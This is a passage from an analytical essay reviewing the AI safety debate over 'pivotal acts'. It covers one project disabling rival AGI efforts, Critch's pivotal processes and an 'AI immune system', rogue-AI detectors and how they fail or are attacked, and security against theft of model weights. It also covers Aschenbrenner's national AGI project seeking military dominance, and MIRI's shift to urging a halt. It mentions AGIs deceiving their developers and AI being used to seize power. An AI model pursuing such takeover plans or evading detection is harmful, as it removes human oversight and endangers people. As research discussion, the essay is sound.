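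Competitors would react well before the pivotal act. People change jobs and talk, so competitors would learn what the project intended. They would try harder to get AGI first, to keep some control over the future and to apply their own theories of alignment. They might also fear for their physical safety, because an attack on their machines could go wrong and hurt them. Frightened people take more risks, so this would create the kind of race that the pivotal act was supposed to end.

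In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch adds that the plan should worry the company's chief executive. If employees are willing to violate other companies' property for the greater good, one of them might leave with a thumb drive and deploy an AGI against the chief executive. Critch was relieved that, as far as he could tell, none of the successful laboratories planned to carry out a pivotal act alone.

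Wentworth accepted that aiming for a pivotal act would cause problems but said that Critch had only listed them. Wentworth argued that to rule out a project aiming to carry out such an act alone, Critch would have to show either that the act is so bad that people should accept a much higher chance of extinction to avoid it, or that aiming for it lowers the chance of extinction little more than aiming for joint action by governments. Wentworth thought that aiming to act alone made success several orders of magnitude more likely, even after allowing for rivals' reactions. Critch replied that Wentworth kept assessing the act in isolation, when a project can't prepare for it without first causing fear and panic.

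Wentworth is right that somebody has to make the comparison, but he doesn't make it either, and he gives no estimate to support a claim as large as "several orders of magnitude." If cooperation has even a 1% chance of working, acting alone can't be a thousand times more likely to work.

Another objection was that a project's attitude would hardly matter, because an aligned AGI would advise it. The AGI would talk the team out of acting alone if that was a mistake, and would persuade a reluctant team to do it if it was the best option. That advice might settle what the project does once it has an AGI, but Critch is describing the years before then, when the project hires people, alienates partners and frightens competitors without an AGI to advise it.

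### Who should hold an off switch

Critch thinks humanity should develop ways to destroy hardware quickly, such as non-nuclear electromagnetic pulse weapons, in case an AGI leaks onto the internet or an irresponsible country develops one unsafely. He would much rather people shut down a runaway AI by disabling its computers than by bombing the building. But he objects to AGI developers being the ones who plan to build these weapons. If they use an AGI to invade other people's property, they also risk being deceived by it.

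Critch's distinction addresses many of the complaints about the laboratory. A company would no longer have to recruit people who want to sabotage its competitors, and rivals would have less reason to fear it. The distinction does less to reduce fear between states. If one country disabled another's computers, the second would probably not be reassured that a public agency did it rather than a private laboratory. To remove that fear, countries would have to agree in advance on who may use the weapons and when.

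Critch agrees with Yudkowsky that humanity needs a large change of course, and that it is unsafe to get all of it from one actor. He therefore separates the outcome from the way people bring it about. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes far more secure and a network of pulse emitters shuts down any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI agents. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on everyone, but a pivotal process if several states and companies each designed, built or installed parts of it in their own jurisdictions.

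He thinks the process would be safer because it could change the world piece by piece, and easier because it wouldn't constantly alarm everybody. He doesn't predict that people will manage it. He asks readers to assume that the immune system would make the world safe, but says it would need many more details and improvements to do so.

### Who would run the immune system

Yudkowsky would not assume that. In a comment on the post, he asked what "way more secure" meant, and whether superhuman AGIs would have to rewrite the world's software to achieve it. A "world global dictatorship" would run the emitters and monitor every computer, and he asked what violence it would use against countries that refused monitoring. He asked whether it would kill their leaders with AI drones to keep civilian casualties down, who would control the drones, and whether the dictatorship would stay friendly to its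 citizens.

Yudkowsky said he had used the example of burning all the GPUs to be frank about how scary pivotal acts are. Critch's plan sounds milder, but perhaps only because it is vague about how anyone would achieve it. Yudkowsky thinks nobody can tell whether it is less scary until Critch makes it more specific.

This is a good reply to the example but a less decisive one to the idea. Yudkowsky keeps his own preferred act secret too, so Critch could also ask him for details. Participating states could enforce rules inside their own borders without a dictatorship, as they already do with nuclear material. A state that won't join is harder to deal with. Unless the others can persuade it or tolerate the risk, someone has to use force, even if twenty governments share the work.

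Another commenter described four possible outcomes for a system that detects rogue AI, which would have to do most of its monitoring automatically. A crude detector that triggers easily shuts down nearly every computer, and one that is hard to trigger misses the rogue AI. An accurate detector that nobody updates would have to be right from the start, even about kinds of AI that didn't yet exist. If engineers keep updating it, a rogue AI can attack the engineers or the updates.

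A commenter who builds hardware and software systems for a living thought people exaggerate what hackers can do. Isolated machines could inspect the traffic and send alerts in a fixed format to a protected supervisor, and people could review each alert before anyone acted. But such a system could fail even if nobody hacked it, because nobody knows what behaviour would reliably show that an AI was rogue. The commenter also suspected that a non-nuclear pulse emitter was basically a missile warhead. That raises the question of what happens if the system is in the United States and the suspected rogue AI is in China.

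In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, Soares argues with a simplified version of Critch, which he warns may misrepresent the real one. This Critch suggests getting the AGI teams to agree not to race or cut corners. Soares thinks the chance for that passed in late 2015. Even if the teams did agree, their alliance would still have to end the acute risk period before somebody outside it ended the world, and it would need leaders who could tell good plans from bad ones. He still supports attempts to form an alliance because it would relieve a lot of the time pressure, and he thinks it would be undignified for the world to end because antitrust law prevented one.

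The imaginary Critch then proposes global regulation. Soares doubts that anyone can get it and suggests practising on pandemics, since the world has just had a warning about them. He thinks officials can't tell real solutions from bad ones, while building an unaligned AGI gets cheaper every year. He does say that sufficiently good global coordination would be enough to win, so Critch's route could work in principle, but he thinks humanity is nowhere near taking it.

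### Whether people should avoid the subject

Bensinger welcomes pivotal processes as an option but doesn't want people to consider only those. He guesses that something local and act-like will be necessary, even if it is less extreme than melting GPUs. Plans with many actors and steps have more places to fail, and he worries that the complexity would make it hard to see which step is supposed to save the world. His distinction between being unlikely to cause harm and being unlikely to be followed by harm also applies here. He is mildly sceptical that renouncing pivotal acts makes a project less dangerous. He is much more sceptical that it makes humanity safer, because an unaligned AGI built elsewhere would still kill everyone, including that project's members.

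Bensinger objects most to making the idea of a pivotal act shameful. Even if Critch thinks there is a 90% chance that no pivotal act will be necessary, humanity needs one in the other 10% of cases, and people who have learned that only villains discuss pivotal acts will be badly prepared. Bensinger fears that a team will suddenly discover it must act and rush into a plan nobody has examined. He would rather have researchers debate possible acts openly for decades, assign probabilities and prepare fallbacks.

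A commenter on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* put the chance that a planned pivotal act would be the solution at 2–5%. Bensinger gave the same estimate for the chance that, if humanity is saved, pivotal processes will be how it happens. He proposed that each side publicly encourage people to take the other side's option seriously.

That seems a sensible bargain for researchers. It doesn't fully answer Critch, who is mostly worried about an AGI company that intends to carry out a pivotal act. Studying such an act is very different from intending to carry one out, but people outside the field may not notice the difference. Another commenter warned that if many people in AI safety advocate a pivotal act, decision makers will trust the whole community less, including members who only want to give advice. Bensinger's open debate would cause this loss of trust, and he doesn't say how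 large he thinks it would be.

### Small steps or sharp turns

The commenter who gave 2–5% thought the disagreement was about more than which plan to choose. The commenter argued that the concept of a pivotal act stops people from considering a process that gets another 20% of AI developers each year to take safety seriously, or from asking which small shifts would together change the outcome. Whether people look for one drastic solution or many small ones depends on how abruptly they expect history to change. Someone nearly certain of doom may welcome a drastic gamble that looks reckless to someone slightly more hopeful.

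Bensinger rejected the picture of a gamble. He compared a pivotal act to the only key that fits a lock, which makes it irrelevant how rarely people use keys. He also denied believing that change is generally sudden. His example was that a washing machine can do things a chariot can't, and nobody expects a smooth series of machines in between. He thinks AGI is an invention that doesn't work until it does, and that general intelligence is powerful because the same abilities serve many sciences. Humans can do chemistry, for example, without having evolved a special faculty for it. If AGI arrives suddenly and is immediately dangerous, somebody will have to act quickly.

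Bensinger's opponent suspected that people at MIRI had started from their conclusion. They expect sudden jumps in what individual systems can do, sudden failures of alignment and sudden rescues, and the opponent thought these beliefs went together more often than they would if each came from separate evidence. Bensinger replied that the need for a sudden rescue follows from the sudden danger. He denied any special attachment to discontinuity, comparing it to the view that some objects aren't spheres.

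I think Bensinger is right about the logic, but his opponent has a point about the evidence. All these beliefs depend heavily on one claim about how AGI will arrive, so they can't support one another, and if that claim is wrong, we would have to abandon most of them.

Kosoy also traces the dispute over pivotal acts to how quickly AI improves. If one actor builds a transformative AI when nobody else is close, that AI's actions decide the future, and it makes sense to talk about a pivotal act. The idea makes much less sense if AI improves in small steps that many actors adopt along the way.

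Kosoy thinks fairly fast progress is plausible, and offers a model in which smooth growth can still surprise people. Christiano had earlier described AI progress with a hyperbola, x = 1/(T − t), where x is the level of technology, t is the time and T is the date at which x becomes infinite. This curve solves the equation dx/dt = x², so growth speeds up as technology improves but never jumps. Kosoy suggests taking the higher of two hyperbolas at each time. One represents AI that helps human researchers in ordinary ways, and the other represents AI designed to improve itself, which starts lower but climbs faster.

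For example, suppose the first curve is 1/(20 − t) and the second is 0.2/(10 − t), with time in years. They cross after seven and a half years. At that moment the level of technology doesn't jump, but it starts growing five times as fast, and the time left before the curve reaches infinity falls from twelve and a half years to two and a half. People who had planned a gradual political process around the first curve would suddenly have ten fewer years. These numbers are only an illustration, but they show that Christiano can be right about smoothness and still have less time than he needs. He thinks AI could go from having a large impact to making the world unrecognisable within years, and possibly months.

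Kosoy shares some of Christiano's dislike of the term "pivotal act", because it carries many assumptions and tends to start unproductive political arguments. She prefers "AI defense system", a defence against unaligned AI. This term leaves open whether one laboratory, several states or a large network of companies would run the system, and whether building it would take a week or ten years. Such a system would still need an aligned AI capable enough to be useful in the defence. Her term therefore keeps Yudkowsky's argument about technical difficulty but drops the assumption of a single actor, which Critch and Christiano dispute.

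### Unnecessary or harmful

If Christiano is right, many contributions can make the world safe enough without a pivotal act. That wouldn't make planning one harmful. A government might reasonably keep a plan for an emergency it never expects to face.

Even if Critch is right that an AGI developer does harm by planning to disable its rivals, disabling them could still be necessary. States would then have to prepare for it, openly and together, because no company could do so safely.

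Bensinger's defence of open discussion answers Critch but doesn't show that Christiano underestimates gradual progress. Yudkowsky addressed his questions about violence to Critch, but Christiano also expects treaties and perhaps a world government, so he should answer them too. Christiano's conclusion would remove one reason to demand operational adequacy, while Critch's would add a requirement missing from Yudkowsky's list, that the project not plan to attack the others.

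## Whether the demands fall with the act

Operational adequacy is expensive. Secrecy slows research, few boards would let their engineers delete the product, and hardly any project has a two-year lead. If no project has to stop all the others, it is fair to ask what anyone would get for the expense. Written out, the dependence claim is an argument with four steps:

1. Demands this costly need a good reason.
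2. The only good reason for them is that they let one project build AGI, keep it from everybody else and use it to stop every other project.
3. No project has to do that.
4. So nobody has a good reason to demand operational adequacy.

No author seems to have made this argument in full. Christiano and Critch both supply step three, Christiano because he thinks the act is unnecessary and Critch because he thinks a developer does harm by planning it. Christiano comes closest to step two in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, where he says that the search for single pivotal acts leads to "unrealistic pictures of what AI labs should do". He doesn't apply this remark to Yudkowsky's list, though a reader easily could, since the list is a picture of what an AI lab should do.

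Critch comes close to step two by a different argument. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), he says people can regulate AI without one laboratory doing all the work or even making all the judgement calls. If one laboratory doesn't make them all, the character of its leaders would seem to matter less. But he never suggests that the laboratory is free to be careless with its code, and he complains that planning a pivotal act makes rivals take more risks. It would be unfair to attribute step four to either of them.

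### What the word "only" has to prove

The argument depends on the word "only" in step two, because removing one reason for a precaution removes the need for it only if there are no other reasons. Suppose a family keeps a gas detector and a fire extinguisher in the kitchen because they have a gas stove. If they switch to an electric stove, they no longer need the detector, but they still need the extinguisher because electric stoves also start fires.

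Anyone who makes the dependence claim therefore has to show, for each demand, that nothing except a pivotal act would justify it. That is a lot to show about six dimensions, and one counterexample is enough to defeat the claim as it stands. Someone could retreat to a weaker version:

- Every demand depends on the act. Without it, a project has no reason to keep secrets, worry about theft or put alignment first.
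- Only the "adequate" grades depend on it. Some security and some caution would be sensible anyway, but not a two-year lead or a server room that a major government can't quietly rob.
- Only the call for a single project depends on it. Several projects could exist, and each would still have to meet the other demands.

One example is enough to refute the claim that every demand falls with the pivotal act. A commenter under Yudkowsky's document pointed out that even car factory robot arms that only tighten nuts have interlocks and panic buttons, because nobody presumes that any one safety system is perfect. Car makers install panic buttons because an arm might hit somebody, not to stop other car makers.

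Engineers apply far stricter standards to more dangerous machines for the same reason. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI* is by a physicist whose former colleagues built guidance systems for submarine-launched nuclear missiles. He thinks the comparison with such work, where it holds, counts against OpenAI and all the other groups racing to develop AGI. That criticism applies to a group whether or not it intends to stop the others.

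### What Yudkowsky wants each demand for

Yudkowsky gives reasons for most of his demands, so one can check how many of them involve an act.

Yudkowsky wants closure and operational security because of the dangerous year, when by his own description the project can't yet carry out even a minimal pivotal act. Someone who stole the system would be just as dangerous whether its owner planned a pivotal act, a commercial product or nothing at all. Christiano accepts the underlying danger, which hardly depends on who runs the system. He thinks that if incredibly powerful unaligned systems were running on a server farm somewhere, people would have very little chance of keeping meaningful control of their future.

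The pivotal act does matter in this reasoning, because it ends the need to guard the system. Once the project can align its system well enough, it acts, and from then on nobody can run a stolen copy. A project that doesn't intend to act has to guard its system until somebody else ends the danger, or until so many rivals have built their own that a theft adds little, which may take longer.

The common good commitment depends more on the act, because Yudkowsky ties it to the veto that the operators would hold over everyone else. A project that never stops anybody never holds this veto, but it may still have a system powerful enough to impose one, and people would then have to trust the project not to do so later. How much of the demand remains depends mostly on how far ahead the strongest project is. If a dozen projects have similar systems, none can dictate to the world, and the motives of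 each matter less.

Trustworthy command is partly a safeguard against the same abuse. But Yudkowsky also wants a board that won't object if the technical leaders delete the code, which they might need to do in any project whose system turns out to be dangerous. A commercial laboratory needs such a board at least as much as a project planning a pivotal act does, because the laboratory's investors are paying for the code they would delete.

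The alignment mindset's aim of building a minimal AGI to stop the next project clearly falls with the pivotal act. A project that isn't going to stop anyone can't use that task to decide how little capability is enough. The preference for weak systems still makes sense for other tasks. One commenter on Critch's essay compared it to the rule that an Android app should have as few permissions as practical, and thought a potentially dangerous AI should likewise be as weak as possible while still doing its job.

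The other components concern not causing a disaster oneself, and their standard is higher without a pivotal act. Yudkowsky can accept nearly even odds of a billion deaths only because he expects everyone to die otherwise and because success would end the danger for good. A company that takes the same risk to sell software offers no comparable benefit, because even if it succeeds, the other projects remain and each takes its own risk.

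### Which thresholds depend on the act

The claim about the "adequate" grades is harder to dismiss, because a reason for some caution may not justify extreme caution. Assessing it requires knowing where each threshold comes from.

The two-year lead is the demand that most plausibly depends on a pivotal act. MIRI wanted the lead so that a project would have time for safety measures, but being ahead of everyone is only one way to have time. A careful project that runs out of time can stop if others can make the world safe. If nobody else can, stopping leaves everything to a careless project. Even if others can, careful projects as a group would still have to keep pace, since Christiano's aligned systems can't protect anyone if they arrive last, but that is a much weaker demand than a two-year lead.

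Yudkowsky wants operational security that would stop a major government because he expects major governments to try to steal the code. Their ability to steal it doesn't depend on what the project plans to do with it. The same reasoning applies to screening staff and keeping the code off outside networks. These thresholds could fall if a stolen system became less deadly or if states became less interested in stealing one, but not merely because the project gave up its plan to stop other projects.

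A commenter on *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* describes a tradeoff between technical and political ability that helps in thinking about the remaining thresholds. Someone with enough technical ability to build a perfectly aligned superintelligence in a basement would need no political ability, and someone with unlimited political ability would need no technical ability. The commenter thinks neither extreme is plausible, so any realistic strategy needs some of both, and a project with less of one needs more of the other. Critch liked this idea and added that political ability does more to preserve coordination and consent.

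If that is right, Yudkowsky's thresholds are high partly because he expects almost no political help. A project that could count on governments to restrain its rivals would need less of a lead and less secrecy. It couldn't relax every requirement, though, because governments that slow down its rivals can't make its own system any better aligned.

The demand for a single project comes closest to falling with the act. Without an act, no project needs a veto over the rest, and the main reason to gather the world's best researchers behind one project disappears. This does little damage to Yudkowsky's list, because he required a single project only for the "excellent" grade. Someone might also want a single project to end the race and gain time for alignment. That reason doesn't depend on a pivotal act, because a project without competitors would have nobody to stop.

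### Why it matters who is right about the act

Christiano and Critch both reject the pivotal act, but their arguments should lead to different security requirements.

If Christiano is right, aligned systems will have patched the security holes and taken the easy profits by the time a dangerous system gets loose. A thief who runs stolen code would then have much less to exploit, so a project might reasonably relax its standards. It could do so because the world had become safer, and it could relax them just as much if some other laboratory were still planning a pivotal act.

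A stolen system would be just as dangerous if Critch's objection is right. He still wants someone other than an AGI developer to be ready to shut down a leaked AGI. So a reader who is persuaded by Critch and unconvinced by Christiano should agree with Yudkowsky about how tightly to guard the code.

### Whether secrecy is any use without an act

The best argument that strict standards depend on a pivotal act is that secrecy only delays rivals, and a delay is useless unless somebody does something with the time.

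In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, somebody asked Yudkowsky whether his grim outlook came mainly from technical or social difficulties. He said technical. Even in a much better social situation, he saw no way for a handful of coordinated projects to stop somebody else from building AGI and killing everyone three months or two years later. He thought the same of a handful of major governments, unless they were willing to start nuclear wars over it.

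A project could meet all six demands, keep its code and ideas secret, and never act. If another group worked out the same ideas two years later and killed everyone, the secrecy would have given eight billion people two more years of life. That is worth a good deal, but it falls well short of what the project's staff gave up publishing to achieve.

However, someone who makes the dependence claim can't consistently use this argument, because it assumes that the delay is useful only for carrying out an act. Anyone who believes that must think an act is necessary, and so must reject step three. If they accept step three and agree that AGI is dangerous, they must think that something else can make the world safe. That will probably take time, and secrecy may provide some.

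If AGI isn't very dangerous, nothing needs to make the world safe and most of the demands fall, but for a reason unrelated to a pivotal act. A better argument that the demands depend on the act is that the alternative to it works best in the open, so secrecy delays the remedy as much as it delays rivals. This is a real difficulty for closure in particular.

A pivotal act may well create a longer delay than secrecy does, but either way people have to use the delay. After a pivotal act, they would still have to solve the full alignment problem during MIRI's stable period. *We should think about the pivotal act again*, a forum post written after the release of GPT-5, asks what would stop people from building new GPUs once someone had burned the old ones. It faults the idea for concentrating on hardware and neglecting people and power structures. In another forum post, *Shutting down all competing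 AI projects might not buy a lot of time*, Thomas Cederborg (2024) argues that pressure can also come from inside the winning group.

### What else could use the delay

A treaty is the obvious alternative to a pivotal act. If secrecy delays rivals by a year, the outsiders Critch hopes to win over with demonstrations have another year to work on regulation. One of his commenters thought a shock such as COVID-19 may change politicians' priorities, even though it doesn't make them any smarter, and that this helps people who have prepared. For example, someone who had already met everyone at the US drug regulator, built the vaccine factories and designed the emergency trials would have found it much easier to get rapid approval.

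Another commenter objected that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. People who discuss pivotal acts mostly imagine a world like the present one, in which they are worried and most institutions aren't. Telling them that the job belongs to the United Nations doesn't help if they have no way to make the United Nations care. This is a fair complaint about relying on a treaty, but it is a poor reason to leak the code, because if politicians are slow to care, those who hope to persuade them need more time.

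Alignment research could also benefit from the delay. Yudkowsky says in *AGI Ruin* that nothing he describes is impossible in principle. If a textbook arrived from a hundred years in the future, with all the simple ideas that work in practice, he thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. So the missing piece is knowledge, which researchers can produce if they have time.

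Nobody knows how long it would take to develop better alignment methods. Christiano argues that society has put very little effort into alignment, so MIRI's failures don't show much about how hard it is. MIRI expected most approaches to AGI to need "long, multi-year delays" before anyone could align them after the fact, and a two-year lead might not be long enough. Better methods also protect people only from developers who use them, and a reckless group might ignore even perfect ones.

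Stronger defences are meant to deal with that group. A commenter on Critch's essay questioned whether other projects would be fatal if the first AGI were safe, since the leading project could help people survive the other projects' mistakes. It could produce vaccines against engineered viruses and help rivals make agreements. It could also threaten to shut down any AI that tried to harm many people, which breaks fewer norms than shutting it down beforehand. The commenter later agreed that attackers often have the advantage, and that being careful might let less cautious projects overtake the first one. The shutdown threat also requires the ability to disable other people's systems, so the project's leaders would need much of the restraint that Yudkowsky asks for.

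Some defences are much more ordinary. A commenter on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* says that people can already build systems that nobody can realistically hack. These systems run code that nobody can modify, have very few outside connections, and may use three separate computers that vote on the results. Consumer machines aren't built this way, because customers want fast internet connections. Extending such designs to power stations and hospitals wouldn't require a superhuman AI, but it would take years of tedious work, and more time would help. The designs wouldn't protect anyone from an AI that attacks by other means, such as a biological virus.

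These possibilities show that secrecy can be useful without a pivotal act, but not that a delay of a few months would be long enough for any of them.

### Which secrets would still be worth keeping

All these uses of the delay require people outside the project to learn something. Officials have to see the danger, other developers need the alignment methods, and whoever runs the power station has to know what to defend against. If the project tells them nothing, they won't know how to use the extra time.

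Another commenter under Yudkowsky's document was "fairly allergic to secrecy" because it tends to produce groupthink, and because each additional person who understands the work can warn the project when it is about to do something stupid. This objection applies with or without a pivotal act, but it is harder to ignore once the project no longer has an overriding reason for secrecy.

Without the act, a project has to be more selective about which research it keeps closed. Bensinger agrees that good outcomes are more likely if knowledge of alignment spreads widely, provided this doesn't bring AGI much closer. A project could publish a way to detect deception in an AI system without revealing how it made the system so capable. It could let officials watch the system break into a test network without giving them the code. Deciding what to share will sometimes be hard, because a method that makes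 an AI more obedient may also make it more useful, and rivals learn that something is possible even from a demonstration.

The table assumes that AGI could kill everyone, that several projects continue, and that none of them tries to stop the rest.

| Dimension | Without the act | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | Stands on other grounds | Someone must be able to delete a dangerous system, whatever its owners hoped to do with it |
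| Research closure | Weakens | Delay still helps, but outsiders need to learn about dangers and alignment methods |
| Opsec | Stands on other grounds | A thief can run a stolen system whatever its owner intended |
| Common good commitment | Weakens | The operators hold no veto over the world, though they may still have great power |
| Alignment mindset | Grows stricter | Each project takes its own risk, and no single success ends the danger |
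| Resources | The two-year lead lapses | Nobody has to finish first, though careful projects must keep pace |

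## Strict demands on other grounds: a national project or a halt

Some of the strictest demands on AGI development come from people who don't want a laboratory to stop its rivals. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wants a government to take charge of the work because he thinks nobody else could keep thieves out or slow down for safety. MIRI now wants nobody to do the work. Both positions still require secrecy, tight security and time.

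### The argument for a government project

Aschenbrenner predicts in *IV. The Project*, one of his *Situational Awareness* essays from June 2024, that the US government will have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expects the laboratories to merge more or less voluntarily, in an arrangement like the one Boeing has with the Defense Department, and doesn't think they have to be nationalised. He also expects Congress to pay for chips and power, and a few hundred core researchers to move to a secure site. He presents this mainly as a forecast, but he also calls it the only sane option.

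He thinks the risk of theft would justify strict standards even if the project never interfered with anyone else's. In 2024, he thought China could take the laboratories' algorithms and their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained system. He doubts any private company could keep out a major intelligence service that made those weights its first priority. Keeping it out would require extreme vetting, constant monitoring, work in rooms built for classified material, limits on researchers' freedom to leave, and physical protection of the data centres. He also worries about leaked ideas, because he thinks one person could explain the key algorithms to a rival in a one-hour call. In Yudkowsky's terms, he is asking for at least adequate opsec and a good deal of closure.

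His other reason is that competing companies can't easily slow down. He expects an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over AI research and each generation helps build a better one. Developers might need to pause for six months during it, or put much of their computing power into alignment. A company that did this alone would fall behind the others, but a merged project could decide to "spend some of our lead". In a companion essay, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he says that a lead of two years rather than two months could easily be decisive. With only two months, he thinks the United States would go through the explosion without stopping, for fear of China.

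Two years is also Yudkowsky's figure for adequate resources, but the two men have very different projects in mind. Yudkowsky wanted to build as little AGI as possible. Aschenbrenner imagines a hundred million AGIs automating AI research and soon producing systems vastly smarter than any human. That is far harder to do safely than one limited task. Aschenbrenner admits he isn't confident that a government would handle the safety decisions competently, but he thinks start-ups would do worse.

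### What a merger would do to racing and theft

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research group, examined the case for merging in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They agree that one project would reduce racing between Western developers, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside the project might race one another, and regulators could restrain several companies without merging them. Competition can also help safety, because rivals scrutinise each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible.

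The effect on racing with China is harder to predict. A faster American project could mean less racing, because a country with a bigger lead can stop later without falling behind. Pooling all Western computing power might create such a lead. But a merger might prompt China to merge its own projects, and China might do it more efficiently. Bureaucracy might slow the American project, or China might try to slow it by blockading Taiwan, on which the United States relies for advanced chips. And if politicians had justified the project as a way to beat China, they would find it harder to pause at the crucial time, even with a large lead.

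That last possibility is the most awkward for Aschenbrenner. He wants a lead so that the project can use part of it for safety, but a project whose founders promised victory may refuse to give up any of it. He hopes for leaders who would make that choice soberly, but he has no mechanism to ensure that they do.

The effect on theft of the model weights is also mixed. A merged project would leave attackers fewer security systems to target, and it would have more money for defence and the best help the government could give. It would also be a more valuable target, so attackers might try harder and start sooner, perhaps before its defences were ready. Some weaknesses grow with the number of people and buildings, so a project much bigger than the companies it replaced could be easier to break into. Forethought expects the weights to be harder to steal but thieves to be more motivated. A merger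 would therefore probably do more to keep the weights from terrorists and small states than from China, which worries Aschenbrenner most.

Davidson and Hadshar see no reason in principle why the government couldn't secure several projects, either by helping the companies or by setting a very high standard and leaving them to meet it, though they concede that they aren't security experts. They tentatively oppose merging the projects, mainly because it would concentrate power, but they are more confident that nobody should be sure either way. They accept that AGI developers need very strong security but dispute that only one developer could have it, so someone can reject a single project and still demand nearly all the security Aschenbrenner wants.

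Governments could also build AGI together, as Forethought discussed in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026). *An international project to develop AGI*, a note in the series, includes a draft treaty in plain English and tentatively concludes that such a project is feasible and desirable. If China joined, the project would need a much smaller lead, since its most capable rival would be a partner. Without China, it would be a larger version of Aschenbrenner's project, with most of the same problems.

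### What the lead is for

Whether a national project involves a pivotal act depends on what it does with its lead. Aschenbrenner wants the lead for several purposes. The safety work he describes doesn't involve a pivotal act, because nobody outside the project has to give anything up.

Once it becomes clear that the United States will win, he also wants it to offer China and other adversaries a deal. They would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept safety rules in return for a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise that America won't interfere in their affairs. His model is the nuclear bargain, in which states that renounced the bomb got help with civilian nuclear power.

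Aschenbrenner also wants military superiority. In the Gulf War, a coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's lost 292 people, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be just as decisive, because the leader might make a century of military progress in less than a decade. Its stealthy, mouse-sized drones might find and disable an enemy's nuclear weapons. The project would also develop ways to shut down rogue superintelligences from other people's careless projects and would use force if necessary to prevent proliferation, which would be a pivotal act carried out by a state instead of a company.

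The bargain is harder to classify because, unlike in ordinary bargaining, the other side may not be free to walk away. Aschenbrenner expects adversaries to accept because they'll know they can't win. American military power would back the agreement, as it backs the nuclear one, and a state that refused would presumably have to face that power. So the deal avoids the violence of a pivotal act only if everyone believes the project could carry one out.

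Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe the American plan more bluntly. They belong to MIRI's Technical Governance Team and write for the team rather than for MIRI as a whole. As they see it, the United States would gain an overwhelming advantage, use it to "quash any competing AI projects" and perhaps force other nations to submit to an international regime under American leadership. They list seven ways for this to fail, any one of which would be enough:

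1. The lead turns out to be too small.
2. Dangerous capabilities reach terrorists or rogue states.
3. The race causes a war.
4. The project runs out of computing power, or its methods stop improving.
5. The AI is misaligned.
6. The advantage isn't decisive, for instance because superintelligence can't prevent a nuclear counterattack.
7. Somebody uses the AI to seize power, or the steps needed to secure the world prove politically impossible.

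Barnett and Scher reject the plan, but they look for ways to make it less dangerous if a government adopts it anyway. They suggest that aiming for one specific strategic capability may be much safer than building superintelligence first and looking for a use afterwards, because an AI built for one capability could be weaker. MIRI gave nearly the same advice in 2017, when it recommended building a minimal AGI for a limited task.

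Giving the pivotal act to a government addresses part of Critch's complaint about private developers, but not Christiano's worry about how other states would react. Those states would have more reason to be afraid, since a government project would have an army from the start.

Forethought wants a lead for a narrower purpose, to leave time for a pause between human-level and superintelligent AI. Davidson and Hadshar would even restrict the leader to keep it from becoming powerful enough to dominate everyone else. One of their rules would require it to sell other projects the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best model. The leader could still stop for a few months to work on alignment, but it would have a much harder time getting far enough ahead to dictate terms. The rule makes secrecy harder, because every buyer would have weights to guard. But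 a project that wants a lead only to gain time for safety can accept a shorter one, and share more, than a project that wants to win.

### How MIRI came to ask for a halt

In 2017, MIRI hoped that an adequate project would end the acute risk period. After its own alignment research failed, its staff spent 2021 and 2022 looking for a better plan and writing up why the situation looked so bad to them.

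Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, announced in January 2024 that MIRI would now mainly try to get major governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. The halt would last until people understood such systems far better and could keep them away from malicious or careless users. Bourgon wrote that until recently MIRI had put much more hope in an "AI-alignment-mediated solution to AGI proliferation", meaning that someone would align an AI and use it to stop AGI from spreading. MIRI had preferred this because an enforced international agreement seemed so obviously difficult.

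Events in 2023 changed that judgement. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 impressed some of MIRI's staff enough that they thought a world-destroying AGI might need few or no further algorithmic advances. The public also took the danger more seriously than MIRI had expected. Yudkowsky's *TIME* article calling for a worldwide stop to large training runs was the magazine's most visited page for a week. The heads of DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. At a US Senate forum that Bourgon attended, Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, opened by asking everyone for their probability of doom. Bourgon still thought policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but every other plan he knew of seemed even less likely to.

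The message soon became simpler. In *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, Duleba (2024) wrote that MIRI aimed to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and believed nothing less would be enough. Yudkowsky and Soares made the case to general readers in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Lisa Thiergart of MIRI disagreed with the new emphasis. In a note on the strategy update, she argued that research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term. She expected to achieve more by persuading laboratories' decision makers with technical evidence than by hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years.

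A commenter on the update questioned the pessimism about alignment, arguing that perhaps only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches and that many of them shared the same assumptions. The commenter compared them to the physicists who spent decades looking for the ether because they all believed in absolute rest, until Einstein dropped that belief and made rapid progress. Another participant, who did expect alignment to come too late, admitted that they would be much less keen on government intervention otherwise.

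So the case for a halt depends on alignment being hard, just as the case for a pivotal act did. MIRI's goal has hardly changed either, since Bourgon still writes about ending the acute risk period, but MIRI has abandoned its hope that an adequate project would appear in time to end it. According to the update, Yudkowsky and Soares even think that humans shouldn't attempt technical alignment at their present level of ability, and should first find ways to make people smarter. If they are right, no project can be adequate now, because a team with the proper alignment mindset would refuse to start.

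### What a halt requires instead

Barnett and Scher separate the ability to stop from the decision to stop. The ability, which they call an "Off Switch", consists of the laws, institutions and technical means for shutting down dangerous AI work anywhere in the world. Using it would halt that work, probably first with a pause of months or years and then with a moratorium that could last decades. They want the switch built now, even if governments disagree about extinction, because its monitoring would also help against terrorists.

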